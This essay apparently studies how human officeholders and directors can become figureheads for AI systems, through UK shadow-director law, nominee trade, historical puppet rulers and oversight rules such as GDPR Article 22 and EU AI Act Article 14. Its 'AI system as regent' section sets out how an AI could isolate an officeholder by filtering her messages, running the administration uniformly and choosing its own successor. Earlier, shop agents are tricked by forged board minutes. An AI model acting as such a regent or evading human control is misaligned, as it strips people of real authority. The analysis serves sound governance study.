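Suppose a company's three directors make 200 decisions a year and follow an AI system's recommendation on 190 of them. If the recommendations came from a retired businessman with no professional role, he would very probably be a shadow director, even if the board had discussed each one properly. But only a person can be a shadow director, and UK law doesn't treat an AI system as a person. To identify a shadow director, a court would have to find a human being or a company whose directions reached the board through the software.

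The most likely candidate is whoever sets the system's aims for that company. For example, a businessman whom a court has disqualified from running companies might write the system's standing instructions and change them whenever he wants a different result. The directors see recommendations from software and may not know that he is involved. On Morritt's reading, their ignorance would not necessarily protect him, because a court can look at what was communicated and what followed without proof of what either side understood. The software would have the same role as the associate in the Ciban case when he was still passing on the owner's wishes.

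It is harder to hold the developer responsible. A firm that sells one model to thousands of businesses has no view about whether a particular client should close its Leeds office, and may not know the office exists. Its training choices may still influence all its customers' decisions in the same way, but it would be a stretch to call that a direction to this client's board. The case for responsibility is stronger if the developer adjusts the system for a particular client and keeps adjusting it.

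A developer in that position might rely on the exception for professional advice, but it would have to accept that the recommendations were its own advice. Software suppliers generally prefer to say that customers use the output at their own risk. A consultancy that uses AI to prepare advice under its own name could claim the exception much more easily. A supplier that only limits what its system may be used for, as OpenAI did when it shut down Victor Miller's chatbot, is like the cautious lender and is unlikely to be a shadow director.

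An individual owner who configured an AI system to run his company's board for him would probably be a shadow director. But section 251 exempts a parent company from a director's general duties if the only reason for treating it as a shadow director is that a subsidiary's board follows its directions. A parent company that installs one AI system in 40 subsidiaries might therefore control all 40 boards without owing the subsidiaries those duties.

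In the simplest case nobody is a shadow director. The three directors bought an ordinary product, wrote its instructions themselves and then got into the habit of accepting its recommendations. This does little to weaken legal accountability, because they remain fully liable for whatever they approve. The situation is more worrying if a predecessor wrote the instructions years ago and the present directors have never looked at them. There is still no outsider directing the company, but the directors couldn't say what the system has been instructed to achieve.

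Those directors have not broken section 173 by following 190 of 200 recommendations if they judged each one worth following, but they might have if they followed a single disastrous one without thinking. No English court seems to have ruled on a board that habitually follows an AI system. One useful approach, suggested by the Conticorp judgment, is to ask whether a director who had thought about the transaction would have refused it.

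The company could also try to make it lawful for directors to obey the system by adding a clause to its constitution, much as RPC's example does for nominees. This would protect the directors only from the charge that they had failed to use independent judgment. They would still have to act in good faith for the company's success and take reasonable care, so they could hardly sign an obviously ruinous contract on the system's instructions. The owners would also keep the final say, because they can vote to add or remove the clause.

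### Identity checks and nominees

Since 18 November 2025, UK directors have had to prove their identity to Companies House, which keeps the company register. The same rule applies to people with significant control, broadly those who own more than a quarter of a company or otherwise control it. A year later, about 90 per cent of live companies had complied and Companies House had verified 12.18 million appointments, according to ABC Money's *About 90% of live companies complete Companies House identity checks after one year* (2026).

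The first convictions came in September 2026. Mondaq's *UK Companies House Warns Directors To Verify Identities After First Prosecutions* (2026) names three directors, who were fined between £80 and £307. One had verified his own identity but let an unverified colleague continue as a director. The checks still have two gaps. Mondaq's *Company Law* (2026) reports that checks on agents who file papers for companies will not start before November 2027. Mondaq's *New Requirements To Verify Your Identity With Companies House* (2025) reports that the government also left for later the checks on companies that serve as directors of other companies.

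The checks make it easy to connect all of one person's directorships, so a modern Croshaw would appear as one man with 3,378 companies. They are less suited to showing "who is really behind a company", which Companies House (2025) claimed they would do. A passport proves that Sarah Petre-Mears exists and is the person who agreed to be a director, which nobody disputed. It doesn't reveal whose papers the courier was carrying. The hidden owner is supposed to declare himself as a person with significant control, but one who hires a sham nominee may not.

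The Financial Action Task Force, an intergovernmental body that sets international standards against money laundering, tightened its Recommendation 24 in 2022. Under the revised version, countries should either ban nominee directors or make sure that the authorities can learn who is behind them. Countries can require nominees to disclose their status and the identity of the nominator, who gives them instructions, or they can license nominees and make them keep records of the same information. The Task Force defines the nominator as an individual, a group of individuals or a legal person.

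A director who simply follows an AI system's recommendations could therefore fill in the form truthfully and name no nominator. If somebody controls the system, the form should name that person, but the director may not know who it is. The form would be more useful if companies had to state which system the board relies on and who can change its instructions. Companies could answer that plainly and honestly, and an investigator could check the answer after a collapse.

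### AI systems with a seat on the board

A few companies have openly put an AI system in the boardroom. In 2014 Deep Knowledge Ventures, a Hong Kong investment firm, said it had appointed VITAL, a program for assessing life-science companies, to its board, though VITAL was never legally a director. In 2024 International Holding Company, a very large Abu Dhabi conglomerate, made an AI system called Aiden Insight a board observer, a role that involves taking part in meetings without voting.

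In October 2025, Samruk-Kazyna, the fund that owns many of Kazakhstan's largest state companies, announced that its AI system, SKAI, would be an independent board member with a vote. Kazakh company law generally allows only human beings on a board, so the vote's legal effect is unclear. It would have no legal effect in the UK, where a director must be a human being or a legal person such as a company.

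SKAI's vote may matter less than it seems. On a board of nine, it would change the result only when the other eight members split evenly. If each of the eight were equally likely to vote either way, this would happen 27 per cent of the time. But board members usually agree. If each had a 90 per cent chance of supporting a proposal, independently of the others, it would happen about once in 200 votes.

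An observer's analysis could have a much larger effect than a single vote if everyone reads it before the discussion starts. Aiden Insight might change five directors' minds on a question where SKAI's one vote would not have changed the result. A company could measure this effect by comparing the directors' provisional views with their final votes, much as a court could with a judge. Neither company seems to have published such a comparison. Public information about both systems comes mostly from announcements by the companies that installed them, and it does not include a decision that would have gone differently without the system.

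### Companies without a human owner

Some lawyers think the human director may already be unnecessary. In *The Implications of Modern Business-Entity Law for the Regulation of Autonomous Systems* (2015), the American law professor Shawn Bayern described a way to give software the practical benefits of legal personality. It uses the limited liability company (LLC), an American form of business whose owners, called members, can write most of its rules. A person sets up an LLC as its only member, adopts an operating agreement that requires the company to do whatever a given program determines, and then resigns. The company can still own property, sign contracts and sue, but it has no human owner who could overrule the program.

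The argument depends on what happens to an LLC with no members. Under a widely used model statute, it dissolves after 90 days without one. Bayern argued that the operating agreement can override this rule, because the statute doesn't list it among the rules that members can't change. Two such companies might also own each other, so that each always had a member.

Lynn LoPucki, another American law professor, accepted in *Algorithmic Entities* (2018) that such companies were possible but thought they would mostly be dangerous. The threat of prison does not deter a program, so a company run by one would appeal to anyone who wants a crime to continue after they leave. He also doubted that governments would stop these companies, because states and countries compete for registration fees and a company can register in one place and do business in another.

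Matthew Scherer replied in *Of Wild Beasts and Digital Analogues* (2018) that Bayern had misread the statutes. Legislatures allowed for a period without members so that a business could survive, for example, the death of its only owner while the heirs made arrangements. On his view, a court considering a deliberately ownerless LLC would look at the law's purpose and refuse to treat a temporary gap as permanent.

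A judge seems more likely to adopt Scherer's reading, because a court rarely has to accept a result that no legislator intended. But the rule would be enforced only if somebody brought a case, and nobody has much reason to do so when an ownerless company pays its bills. Wyoming has taken a middle course since 2021, letting certain LLCs hand much of their management to software while still requiring them to have members.

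The dispute may matter less in practice than the nominee trade. A company needs a bank account, and banks ask which humans own or control their customers. Someone who wanted software to run a business would find it simpler to pay a nominee a few hundred pounds a year than to test Bayern's theory in court. Section 155 requires each company to have at least one human director but doesn't limit how many companies that person may serve. The nominee would be breaching his duties, as Taylor did, but settling the consequences of Taylor's signatures took three courts and nearly 20 years.

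### Agents with human staff

AI systems have begun to run small businesses, with people doing the physical work. In 2025 Anthropic and Andon Labs, a firm that tests AI agents, let a version of Claude manage a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. Claude chose the stock, found suppliers, set prices and asked Andon's staff to fill the shelves. The shop lost money, partly because customers talked Claude into discounts and it sold some goods below cost.

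Later versions did better, but a trial that December in the newsroom of the *Wall Street Journal* went badly. A second AI agent, acting as chief executive, was supposed to keep the shopkeeper disciplined, but a journalist produced forged minutes in which a board suspended the chief executive's powers, and the agents gave the stock away. Like the director in the Ciban case, they had followed instructions that appeared to come from people with the authority to give them. A human manager might have called a board member to check.

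In 2026 Andon Labs gave an agent a real shop in San Francisco and let it hire people to work there. The agent interviewed applicants and told the staff what to do, but Andon Labs remained their legal employer and owed them their wages whatever the agent decided. The company could also change the agent's instructions or switch it off, and it published what happened. An owner who wanted to hide could use the same software to run a business without telling the staff, the bank or the registered director who had set it up.

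## Puppet rulers, and when a nominal office regained power

Nominee directors seldom turn on the people who give them orders, and outsiders rarely hear about it when they do. Puppet rulers are better documented. Some lost even their titles, while others signed what they were told to sign for years and then dismissed whoever had been governing in their name. Their histories are a rough test of whether officeholders who decide nothing still have power they could use.

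### Replacing the king

For over 250 years the Merovingian family ruled the Franks, whose kingdom covered much of modern France, the Low Countries and western Germany. By the early eighth century the mayor of the palace, the chief officer of the court, held the real power. Einhard, in *The Life of Charlemagne*, describes a king who had only one small estate and whatever allowance the mayor chose to give him. He travelled by ox cart, and when foreign ambassadors came he gave them answers that others had suggested or forced on him.

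The Merovingian king's title was still worth something. In about 656 Grimoald, an earlier mayor of the palace, sent the young Merovingian heir to Ireland and put his own son on the throne. Rival Franks captured Grimoald and killed him. Charles Martel, a later mayor, was more careful. When King Theuderic IV died in 737, Charles left the throne empty and governed until his own death four years later. His sons Pippin and Carloman then faced revolts, and in 743 they made another Merovingian, Childeric III, king, probably to strengthen their own position. A mayor with an army could evidently do without a king for a while, but nearly a century passed after Grimoald's attempt before a mayor could safely take the title.

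According to the Internet Medieval Sourcebook's *Annals of Lorsch* (1905), a translation of Frankish annals, Pippin sent a bishop and a chaplain to ask Pope Zacharias about kings who had the title but no real authority. The pope replied that it would be better to give the title to the man who had the power. Pippin became king, and Childeric lost his long hair, the mark of his family, and went to a monastery.

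Historians now doubt much of this story. Costambeys, Innes and MacLean (2014), in *The creation of Carolingian kingship to 800*, rely mainly on two legal documents, one dated 20 June 751, when Pippin was still mayor of the palace, and one dated 1 March 752, when he was king. The Frankish accounts of the months between probably date from after 768, when Pippin's sons had succeeded him and needed their father to look like a lawful king. No source written in Rome at the time confirms the pope's answer. McKitterick (2000), in *The Illusion of Royal Power in the Carolingian Annals*, doubts that the pope was involved in 751 at all. She quotes the sixteenth-century lawyer François Hotman, who suspected that the new dynasty had found clever men to exaggerate the idleness of the old one.

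Einhard grew up under the protection of Pippin's son Charlemagne, so his story of the ox cart may be partly propaganda. Anyone who takes over an office has a reason to claim that its last holder did nothing. But Childeric's weakness can't be wholly invented, since he owed his throne to Pippin and no one is known to have fought for him.

In 754 a different pope, Stephen, came to Francia and anointed Pippin and his two sons, after Pippin had promised to defend the Roman church against the Lombards. The ceremony gave the family a religious claim to the throne that didn't depend on Merovingian blood.

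### A ruler the army could do without

Puyi, the last emperor of China, lost his throne as a child in 1912. In 1931 the Kwantung Army, the Japanese force stationed in Manchuria, occupied the region and wanted a ruler who would make the conquest look like an independence movement. The judgment of the IMTFE, the Allied tribunal that tried Japan's wartime leaders in Tokyo, describes how the army got one.

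A Japanese colonel, Kenji Dohihara, visited Puyi in the Chinese city of Tientsin and offered him the throne of an independent state. While Puyi hesitated, he received a bomb hidden in a basket of fruit. Dohihara then used local criminals to start a riot, and during it he took Puyi in a car guarded by men with machine guns to a waiting boat. The Japanese army kept Puyi in one hotel and then moved him to another, saying that he was getting too many undesirable visitors. In March 1932 he took office as regent of the new state, Manchukuo. The next day he appointed the officials the Japanese had listed for him.

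Puyi's name was useful to the army, but he had little bargaining power. Dohihara had told a Japanese diplomat that if Puyi refused, he would report that the plan was hopeless and that he was considering an alternative. Puyi left one formal invitation to lead the state unanswered, then accepted a second on the advice of another Japanese colonel, so even his reluctance may have been staged.

Much of what we know about Puyi's helplessness comes from his own account. TIME's *Royal Nonentity* reports that Soviet forces captured him in August 1945 and lent him to the Tokyo tribunal as a witness, on condition that he stay under their control. He testified that in 1940 the Japanese emperor gave him a sacred Shinto mirror and sword and sent him home to spread the religion. In TIME's *Unkindest Cut* he calls this his greatest humiliation. He had good reason to sound powerless, because China might have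 tried him as a traitor, and he later admitted in his memoirs that he had withheld facts to protect himself. Even so, the army's control is not in serious doubt. The tribunal found that Japanese military power alone sustained the independence movement.

The army had also acted before its own superiors approved. Japan's foreign minister had told his consul in Tientsin to stop Dohihara, who answered that the Kwantung Army might break away from the government. The cabinet in Tokyo approved its policy on Manchukuo on 12 March 1932, three days after Puyi's inauguration. Although the ministers had formal authority over the army, they were largely accepting what it had already done.

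### Refusing to sign

In March 1990, Belgium's parliament passed a bill allowing abortion in the first 12 weeks of pregnancy for women in distress. No bill could become law without the king's signature, and King Baudouin, a devout Roman Catholic, told the prime minister that his conscience would not let him sign. Royal Central, a website about monarchies, quotes him asking whether it was normal that he was the only Belgian who had to act against his conscience.

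The ministers declared the Belgian king unable to reign, took over his powers and promulgated the law themselves (Los Angeles Times, 1990). Parliament restored him the following day. Nobody voted against his return, but 93 of the 338 members present abstained, and some wanted to reduce the monarch's privileges, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Belgian King Back on Throne but Future Remains in Doubt*.

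The constitutional article that the ministers used was meant for a king who could not carry out his duties. Behrendt and Vrancken (2018) describe its earlier use in 1940, when Baudouin's father, Leopold III, had surrendered to the invading Germans. The ministers then exercised the king's powers in the name of the Belgian people. Baudouin, by contrast, was free, healthy and in the palace, so calling him unable to reign was a legal convenience, and it worked because he agreed to it. Nobody knows what the ministers would have done if he had insisted that he was able to reign and was refusing to sign.

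Luxembourg dealt with a similar refusal more permanently. In 2008 Grand Duke Henri said he would not approve a law on euthanasia, and parliament changed the constitution so that laws no longer needed his approval. In both countries an elected majority overrode a hereditary monarch, which most people would consider the right result. But the people an officeholder is resisting could use the same methods when she refuses to sign something harmful, if they can declare her unavailable or rewrite the rule that requires her signature.

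In constitutional law, a reserve power is a legal power that an officeholder normally leaves unused but could use in a crisis. No British monarch has refused a bill since 1708, and a power unused for three centuries may be hard to revive. But a reserve power did work in Australia in 1975. The governor-general, Sir John Kerr, who represented the Queen, dismissed the prime minister, Gough Whitlam, because the Senate would not pass his budget. Whitlam could have advised the Queen to dismiss Kerr, so Kerr gave him no warning. Kerr appointed the opposition leader, Malcolm Fraser, in his place, and Fraser's allies in the Senate passed the budget that afternoon. Kerr then dissolved parliament before Whitlam's majority in the lower house could make him reverse the dismissal. Officials obeyed the new government, and Fraser won the election that followed.

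Kerr had a replacement ready and acted within a few hours. Baudouin wanted to avoid signing a law and had no rival government ready that would abandon it.

### Figureheads behind figureheads

Medieval Japan had several layers of nominal rulers. The emperor reigned in Kyoto, but a retired emperor often ran the court for him. The shogun, whom the emperor appointed as military ruler, had his own government in Kamakura. From 1203, regents of the Hojo family controlled the shogun. After 1256, the head of the Hojo family could pass the regent's title to a relative and keep the power. By the early fourteenth century, the head of the family was a boy, Hojo Takatoki, and his relatives and retainers made his decisions.

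By the successor test, a new shogun would have made very little difference to this government, and the Hojo in fact replaced several. They brought small boys from Kyoto to fill the post and tended to send them home once they had grown up. A new regent might not have mattered much either. If an enemy had removed the regent, power would not automatically have gone back to the shogun, because the people who had directed the regent could have found another.

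Two emperors tried to take back control. In 1221 the retired emperor Go-Toba called on Japan's warriors to attack the Hojo. Most of the Kamakura shogunate's vassals stayed loyal, and its army took Kyoto within about a month. The Hojo exiled Go-Toba to the remote Oki islands. Emperor Go-Daigo plotted against them in 1331. He failed too, and they soon exiled him to the same islands, but he escaped in 1333. Ashikaga Takauji, a general the Hojo had sent to crush the revolt, changed sides and captured Kyoto for him. Another former vassal took Kamakura, and the Hojo leaders killed themselves.

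The emperors had much the same title and claim to obedience on both occasions. By 1333, though, many warriors resented the Hojo. These warriors had helped drive off two Mongol invasions, but because the fighting was defensive, there was no conquered land to reward them with. They soon became dissatisfied with Go-Daigo as well. Takauji turned against him and by the end of 1336 had installed a different emperor in Kyoto. Go-Daigo had governed for about three years.

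Another dynasty of shoguns, the Tokugawa, took power in 1603 and for two and a half centuries generally conducted foreign affairs without asking the emperor. In 1858 their government asked Emperor Komei to approve an unpopular trade treaty with the United States. By asking, it had admitted that his consent was worth having, but when he refused, it signed the treaty anyway. The shogunate's opponents, led by the domains of Satsuma and Choshu in the south-west, took up the emperor's cause.

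Komei died in early 1867. In January 1868 troops from Satsuma and its allies occupied the palace gates and announced that his son, the 15-year-old emperor now known as Meiji, had resumed the government of Japan. Their army was smaller than the shogun's, but it carried a brocade banner that marked it as the emperor's, and some of the shogun's allies changed sides during the fighting near Kyoto. The shogun retreated and later gave up. Meiji himself had done almost nothing, and the men who had acted in his name went on to run the new government.

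### Reaching someone who could help

The Rana family had governed Nepal as hereditary prime ministers since 1846 and kept the kings under close watch. On 6 November 1950, King Tribhuvan left with most of his family, supposedly for a day in the country, and drove into the Indian embassy. The prime minister, Mohan Shumsher, crowned the one prince left behind, Tribhuvan's three-year-old grandson Gyanendra. India flew Tribhuvan to Delhi and refused to recognise Gyanendra as king.

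Meanwhile the Nepali Congress, an opposition party based in India, sent armed rebels across the border. Some of its money came from wealthy members of the Rana family whose branches could not inherit the prime minister's post. Mohan gave way in January 1951, and in February Tribhuvan returned and announced the end of Rana rule. Tribhuvan had no regiment of his own, but India and the rebels put pressure on the Ranas that he could never have applied from the palace.

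Victor Emmanuel III of Italy made Mussolini prime minister in 1922 but kept the legal power to dismiss him and the loyalty of the army's officers, who swore their oath to the king. He did not act against Mussolini when Fascists murdered the opposition politician Giacomo Matteotti in 1924, or for many years afterward. By July 1943 Italy was losing the war and Allied troops were in Sicily. The Fascist Grand Council voted 19 to 8, with one abstention, to ask the king to take back command of the armed forces. The vote did not bind him, but it showed that Mussolini's own party had split. That afternoon the king told Mussolini that Marshal Pietro Badoglio would replace him, and military police arrested Mussolini as he left.

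In September 1943 German troops occupied Rome and much of Italy, and the king fled south. German paratroopers freed Mussolini, who led a new Fascist state in the north. Italians abolished the monarchy in a referendum in 1946, partly because the king had waited so long to dismiss Mussolini.

King Juan Carlos of Spain had much less time to decide. On 23 February 1981 about 200 armed civil guards seized the lower house of parliament while nearly every minister was inside, and a general in Valencia sent tanks into the streets. Senior civil servants formed an emergency government, which ran the country for about 14 hours. The constitution of 1978 had taken away the king's power to govern but left him supreme commander of the armed forces. He spent the evening telephoning the generals who commanded Spain's military regions. After rebel soldiers ended their occupation of the state television headquarters,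 a crew recorded a message from him at the palace. Shortly after one in the morning he appeared on television in uniform and said that he would not accept any attempt to interrupt democracy by force.

The plotters had led other officers to believe that Juan Carlos supported them, so his refusal did more damage to the plot than a politician's would have. Many of the generals had served the dictator Francisco Franco, who had chosen Juan Carlos as his successor, so they could obey the king without feeling that they had changed sides. His office had also been ceremonial for little more than two years, so soldiers had had little time to lose the habit of obeying him.

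### What the recoveries had in common

The table compares these cases on five points.

| Ruler | Who held force | Whom the ruler could reach | Was the ruler's consent needed? | Replacement | Allies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Childeric III, 751 | Pippin | Unknown | Not once Pippin had another claim | Pippin himself | None known |
| Puyi, 1932 | Japanese army | Mostly people the army allowed | Useful to the army | The army was willing to look for one | None with soldiers |
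| Baudouin, 1990 | Elected government | Anyone | Yes, until ministers suspended him | The ministers | Few who would block the law |
| Go-Toba, 1221 | The Hojo | Warriors, mainly around Kyoto | No | Another emperor | Too few warriors |
| Go-Daigo, 1333 | The Hojo, until vassals deserted | Warriors, after his escape | No | A rival emperor | Ashikaga Takauji and others |
| Tribhuvan, 1950 | The Ranas | India, after his escape | Mainly for foreign recognition | A child India rejected | India, rebels, discontented Ranas |
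| Victor Emmanuel III, 1943 | Italian army, with German forces nearby | Generals and Fascist dissidents | Yes, to appoint a government | None ready | Officers, part of the Fascist leadership |
| Juan Carlos, 1981 | A divided army | Generals and the public | The plotters relied on his name | None ready | Most commanders, civil servants |
| Meiji, 1868 | The shogun and his opponents | The court around him | Both sides wanted it | None ready | Satsuma and Choshu |

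The legal need for a ruler's signature explains less than one might expect. Belgian law required Baudouin's signature more clearly than Nepal's politics required Tribhuvan's, but Baudouin's refusal to sign delayed a law by only days, while Tribhuvan's flight helped bring down a government. Having a replacement available also explains little by itself. The Ranas put one on the throne within a day, but it mattered much more that the people whose support they needed would not accept him.

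Most of the recoveries seem to have needed three things. Some people with weapons, money or control of the administration still had to treat the ruler's word as a reason to act. The ruler had to be able to reach them before the real government could prevent it. And they had to reject any substitute whom that government offered. A crisis usually helped, because it gave the regent's supporters a reason to look for another leader, but it was not enough without these three conditions. When Manchukuo collapsed during the Soviet invasion of August 1945, Puyi had no army or party of his own to help him take power, and Soviet troops captured him.

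Meiji fits this account badly. He was 15, he had not made contact with anyone, and the palace's new guards were not acting on his instructions. The office regained power because other people could issue orders in its name, which is also why it had been useful to the shoguns. We could treat 1868 as a change of regents and not count it as a recovery. That may be more accurate, but the imperial banner still persuaded some of the shogun's allies to desert, so the title clearly had some force of its own. An officeholder who hopes to use that force should expect her rescuers to want something in return.

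These conditions are also rather loose. They nearly amount to the claim that a ruler regains power when enough powerful people want him to, and it is usually possible to find such people afterwards. They are more useful as a list of things to check beforehand, such as whom the officeholder can call and whether those people would recognise an order from her.

### Failed attempts

Famous cases are a poor basis for estimating the chance that a puppet ruler will regain power, because people remember the rulers who succeeded. Japan's official list has 39 emperors between Go-Toba's abdication in 1198 and Meiji's accession in 1867. Several of them had influence at court as retired emperors, but only Go-Daigo regained control of the national government, though many of the others may never have tried. He held it for about three years.

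An earlier king of Nepal, Rajendra, also went to India and tried to return. In late 1846 he left for the holy city of Benares, where he plotted against Jung Bahadur, the first Rana prime minister. The following year the army declared Rajendra's adult son king in his place. When Rajendra crossed back into Nepal with a small force, soldiers captured him, and he spent the rest of his life in confinement. A century later, Tribhuvan had the support of a friendly Indian government, and his rival for the throne was a three-year-old child.

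Some puppet rulers died trying to regain power. In 260 the Chinese emperor Cao Mao, aged about 19, told three officials that he was going to attack his regent, Sima Zhao. Two of them immediately warned the regent. Cao Mao led his guards and servants out of the palace anyway, and some of the regent's men hesitated to fight him, until one of them killed him with a spear. Sima Zhao had the killer executed, chose another emperor from the same family, and governed as before. Sima Zhao's son took the throne about five years later.

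Even in the confrontation that killed Cao Mao, his title made armed men hesitate for a moment. The title still had some latent power, but so little that it would be reckless to rely on it.

### An AI system as regent

The regents in these stories were people, which gave their figureheads chances to regain power. Charles Martel's death led to revolts that made his sons want a king again. The Ranas quarreled over the succession, and the Hojo lost their army when its generals changed sides. An AI system that directs a mayor or a president does not grow old or have family disputes over succession. If the system only drafts papers, however, human officials and police still carry out the orders, and they can desert it as Takauji deserted the Hojo.

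If AI systems also run the administration, as in the scenario that Kulveit and colleagues describe, the officeholder may have no suitable person to turn to for help. Suppose that ten regional commands answer to the system, and the president needs at least three of them to obey her instead. If each has a human commander with a 30 per cent chance of siding with her, and they decide independently, she has about a 62 per cent chance of getting three. If copies of one AI model with the same 30 per cent chance run all ten, they will probably all respond alike, and her chance falls to 30 per cent. The same uniformity would help her if she needed eight of the ten, raising her chance from about 0.2 per cent to 30. Human commanders are never wholly independent, because they watch one another, so the real difference would be smaller. But a few refusals are often enough to stop an illegal order, and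 copies of a single model are less likely than human commanders to produce them.

When a supplier withdraws an AI model, somebody has to choose its successor and write the new model's instructions. An officeholder who takes part in that choice gets a chance to regain power every year or two, far more often than most kings did. She loses that chance if the outgoing system writes the specification, tests the candidates and recommends the winner, much as a regent might name his own successor.

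She may also control something the system needs. Einhard's king lived on an allowance from the mayor of the palace, but a city pays its AI supplier and can stop paying. A national government may be able to order the shutdown of a data centre on its territory. Neither step requires the system's agreement, but someone has to carry it out. The mayor needs a finance officer who can stop the payments and staff who can keep the city running afterwards, or she will face the same poor fallback that weakens her veto over a budget. The president needs engineers who can get into the building and believe the order came from her.

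That belief may become harder to create. In 1981 the generals could recognise the king's voice on the telephone, and viewers had little reason to doubt that it was him on television. AI can now imitate both voices and faces. An official who gets an unexpected call from the mayor may sensibly hang up, or ask the city's own system whether the call was genuine. If that system also filters the mayor's messages, she could be as isolated in her office as Puyi was in his hotel.

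An AI system cannot take the title for itself as Pippin did while the law reserves it for human beings. It needs a human in the post, but not necessarily the current one. Shareholders may be able to remove a difficult nominee director with a single vote. A mayor with a fixed term is safer. To remove her before the next election, the people behind the system would probably have to persuade a court or council that she was unfit or had broken the law, and a public hearing would give her time to find allies.

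## Rules and procedures meant to keep the human decision real

Legislators and judges have tried several ways to make sure that the official who signs a decision has also made it. To compare them, suppose that a woman with a spinal injury applies for a disability benefit. On page 19 of her 30-page file, her doctor writes that she can't stand for more than ten minutes. An AI system gives her 38 points against a pass mark of 50 and drafts a refusal, with a summary that leaves out the doctor's letter. An official opens the summary, sees the score and approves the refusal after 20 seconds.

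### When a score is the decision

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects for them or affects them about as seriously. An organisation may automate such a decision if it is necessary for a contract with the person, if the person has explicitly consented, or if a law authorises it and protects the person's interests. Refusing someone a benefit clearly has a legal effect, but it is harder to say whether the refusal was "solely" automated if an official looked at it for 20 seconds.

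In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the EU's highest court dealt with a similar problem by looking at an earlier step. A lender had refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA, a German credit agency, gave her a poor score. When she asked how it had calculated the score, SCHUFA described its methods in broad terms, withheld the details as a trade secret and said that its customers made the actual decisions. If that was right, nobody had to explain the refusal to her, because SCHUFA had decided nothing and the lender generally wouldn't know how the score worked.

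The court held that calculating the score was itself a decision when lenders drew strongly on it. A German court had found that banks refused loans to people with poor scores "in almost all cases". No human took part in the calculation, so Article 22 prohibited it unless one of the exceptions applied. The prohibition applies even if nobody complains. The legal blog Verfassungsblog (2023) points out that the ruling depends on a factual finding about how banks use the score.

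If an outside company supplies the disability scores and the office refuses nearly everyone below 50, then on the SCHUFA reasoning the company's score is the decision, and it hardly matters whether the official spent 20 seconds on it or 40. The ruling is less useful if the office runs the system itself. The court was worried that, with three parties involved, the credit agency and the lender could each avoid the duty to explain. An office that both calculates the score and acts on it can't avoid the duty that way, so a judge might go back to asking whether the official took a real part in the decision.

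Relying on what happens in "almost all cases" has the same weakness as relying on approval rates, which may be high only because the score is accurate.

Winning this argument would not get the woman her benefit, because national law may authorise automated benefit decisions. But the court said such a law must at least let her ask for a human to intervene, give her own view and challenge the result. She could also demand "meaningful information about the logic involved". In February 2025, the same court held in a case about the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria that this means an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to the person's data. Such an explanation could help her if it showed that the system had not taken account of what her doctor said.

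Breaking the rule can be expensive. Rijo (2026), in *Explaining automated decision-making*, links a fine of €825 million on Uber to Article 22.

### What counts as involvement in Britain

Britain kept the GDPR when it left the EU but rewrote this part of it in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. The new Article 22A, in the chapter *Rights of the data subject*, treats a decision as solely automated "if there is no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". Anyone applying this test must consider how far the decision depended on profiling, which means using personal data to evaluate someone. According to Erskine-Fox's *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*, the change took effect on 5 February 2026 and does not apply to earlier decisions. The Act also lets organisations automate most significant decisions if they provide safeguards. The old rule prohibited this,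 with a few exceptions.

The regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO, now the Information Commission), explained the test in draft guidance, *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026). The reviewer should understand the system's limits, take account of the relevant data and have the authority to change the result. She should review every person's case before the decision takes effect. Spot checks are not enough, because unchecked decisions have no human involvement.

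People who only designed the system or typed in the data don't count either. Excluding them would have made the Polish job centres' profiling look more automated than it was, because the clerks had most of their influence when choosing how to enter the answers.

The ICO's *Meaningful human involvement*, part of a report on recruitment, also describes a case very like the 20-second refusal. A hiring manager uses software that marks candidates red, amber or green. She is trained to review every candidate, but she reads the green applications and only glances at the red ones before rejecting them. The ICO considers those rejections solely automated. She may well have made real decisions about the green candidates, so successful applicants can get a human decision while those she rejects do not.

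On this reasoning, the woman who applied for the benefit has a good case, although the ICO does not set a minimum time for a review. If she is right, the office would have to tell her about the automated decision, let her respond and contest it, and have a human look at it if she asked. It could have avoided those duties by having the official review the file properly. But the law also gives an office a reason to describe a brief look as a review, because that claim lets it avoid the same duties, at least until somebody investigates.

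Official statistics depend on the same claims about human involvement. ICO's *Update to automated decision making guidance* (2026), a draft assessment of the guidance's likely effects, reports that only 1 per cent of British businesses with digital personal data said in 2024 that they used automated decision-making. It suggests the figure is low because many systems keep some human involvement. Among organisations using AI, 84 per cent said they checked its output and 67 per cent said they did so significantly. But most employers in the recruitment report also believed they had meaningful human involvement, and the ICO's evidence indicated that they did not. The recruitment report also cites a survey of 1,000 British recruitment professionals in which 37 per cent said they automated rejections entirely.

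Data Protection Report's *ICO blog post on AI and solely automated decision making* (2019) describes the regulator's advice that reviewers must be confident that nobody will penalise them for overriding the system. They need this confidence as well as legal authority to overrule the system, because the authority does not reduce the extra blame they may expect for a mistaken override.

The guidance will feed into a statutory code of practice, which courts will have to take into account. According to Mondaq's *The UK ICO’s New Statutory Duty To Produce An AI Code* (2026), the code will probably not take effect until 2027.

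From 10 December 2026, organisations in Australia must disclose in their privacy policies that they use a computer program to make significant decisions or to help people make them. According to Holding Redlich's *OAIC Guidance And How Private Sector Organisations Can Prepare* (2026), this includes programs that are a key factor in a human's decision, so a person's signature does not remove the duty. An Australian in the woman's position could learn from the privacy policy that such a program exists, but not what it did with page 19.

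### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act of 2024 starts at an earlier stage, when a supplier designs the system. Article 14 covers "high-risk" systems, including those that public authorities use to decide who may receive essential benefits. The supplier must design the system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, interpret its output, stay aware of automation bias, disregard or reverse a result, and stop the system. Under Article 26, the office using the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. For some uses of remote biometric identification, such as matching faces on video, Article 14 generally requires two people to confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it.

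The duties for high-risk systems were due to start in August 2026, but an amending law that took effect in July postponed them. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to listed uses such as benefits, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that EU safety law already covers.

Even when Article 14 applies, it may not change the 20-second refusal. A supplier could build a screen with a warning about errors, a link to all 30 pages and a large button for rejecting the draft, and the official could still approve the refusal without opening the link. Article 14 concerns what she is able to do, but whether she has time to do it depends mostly on how many files her manager gives her.

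### Surrendering discretion

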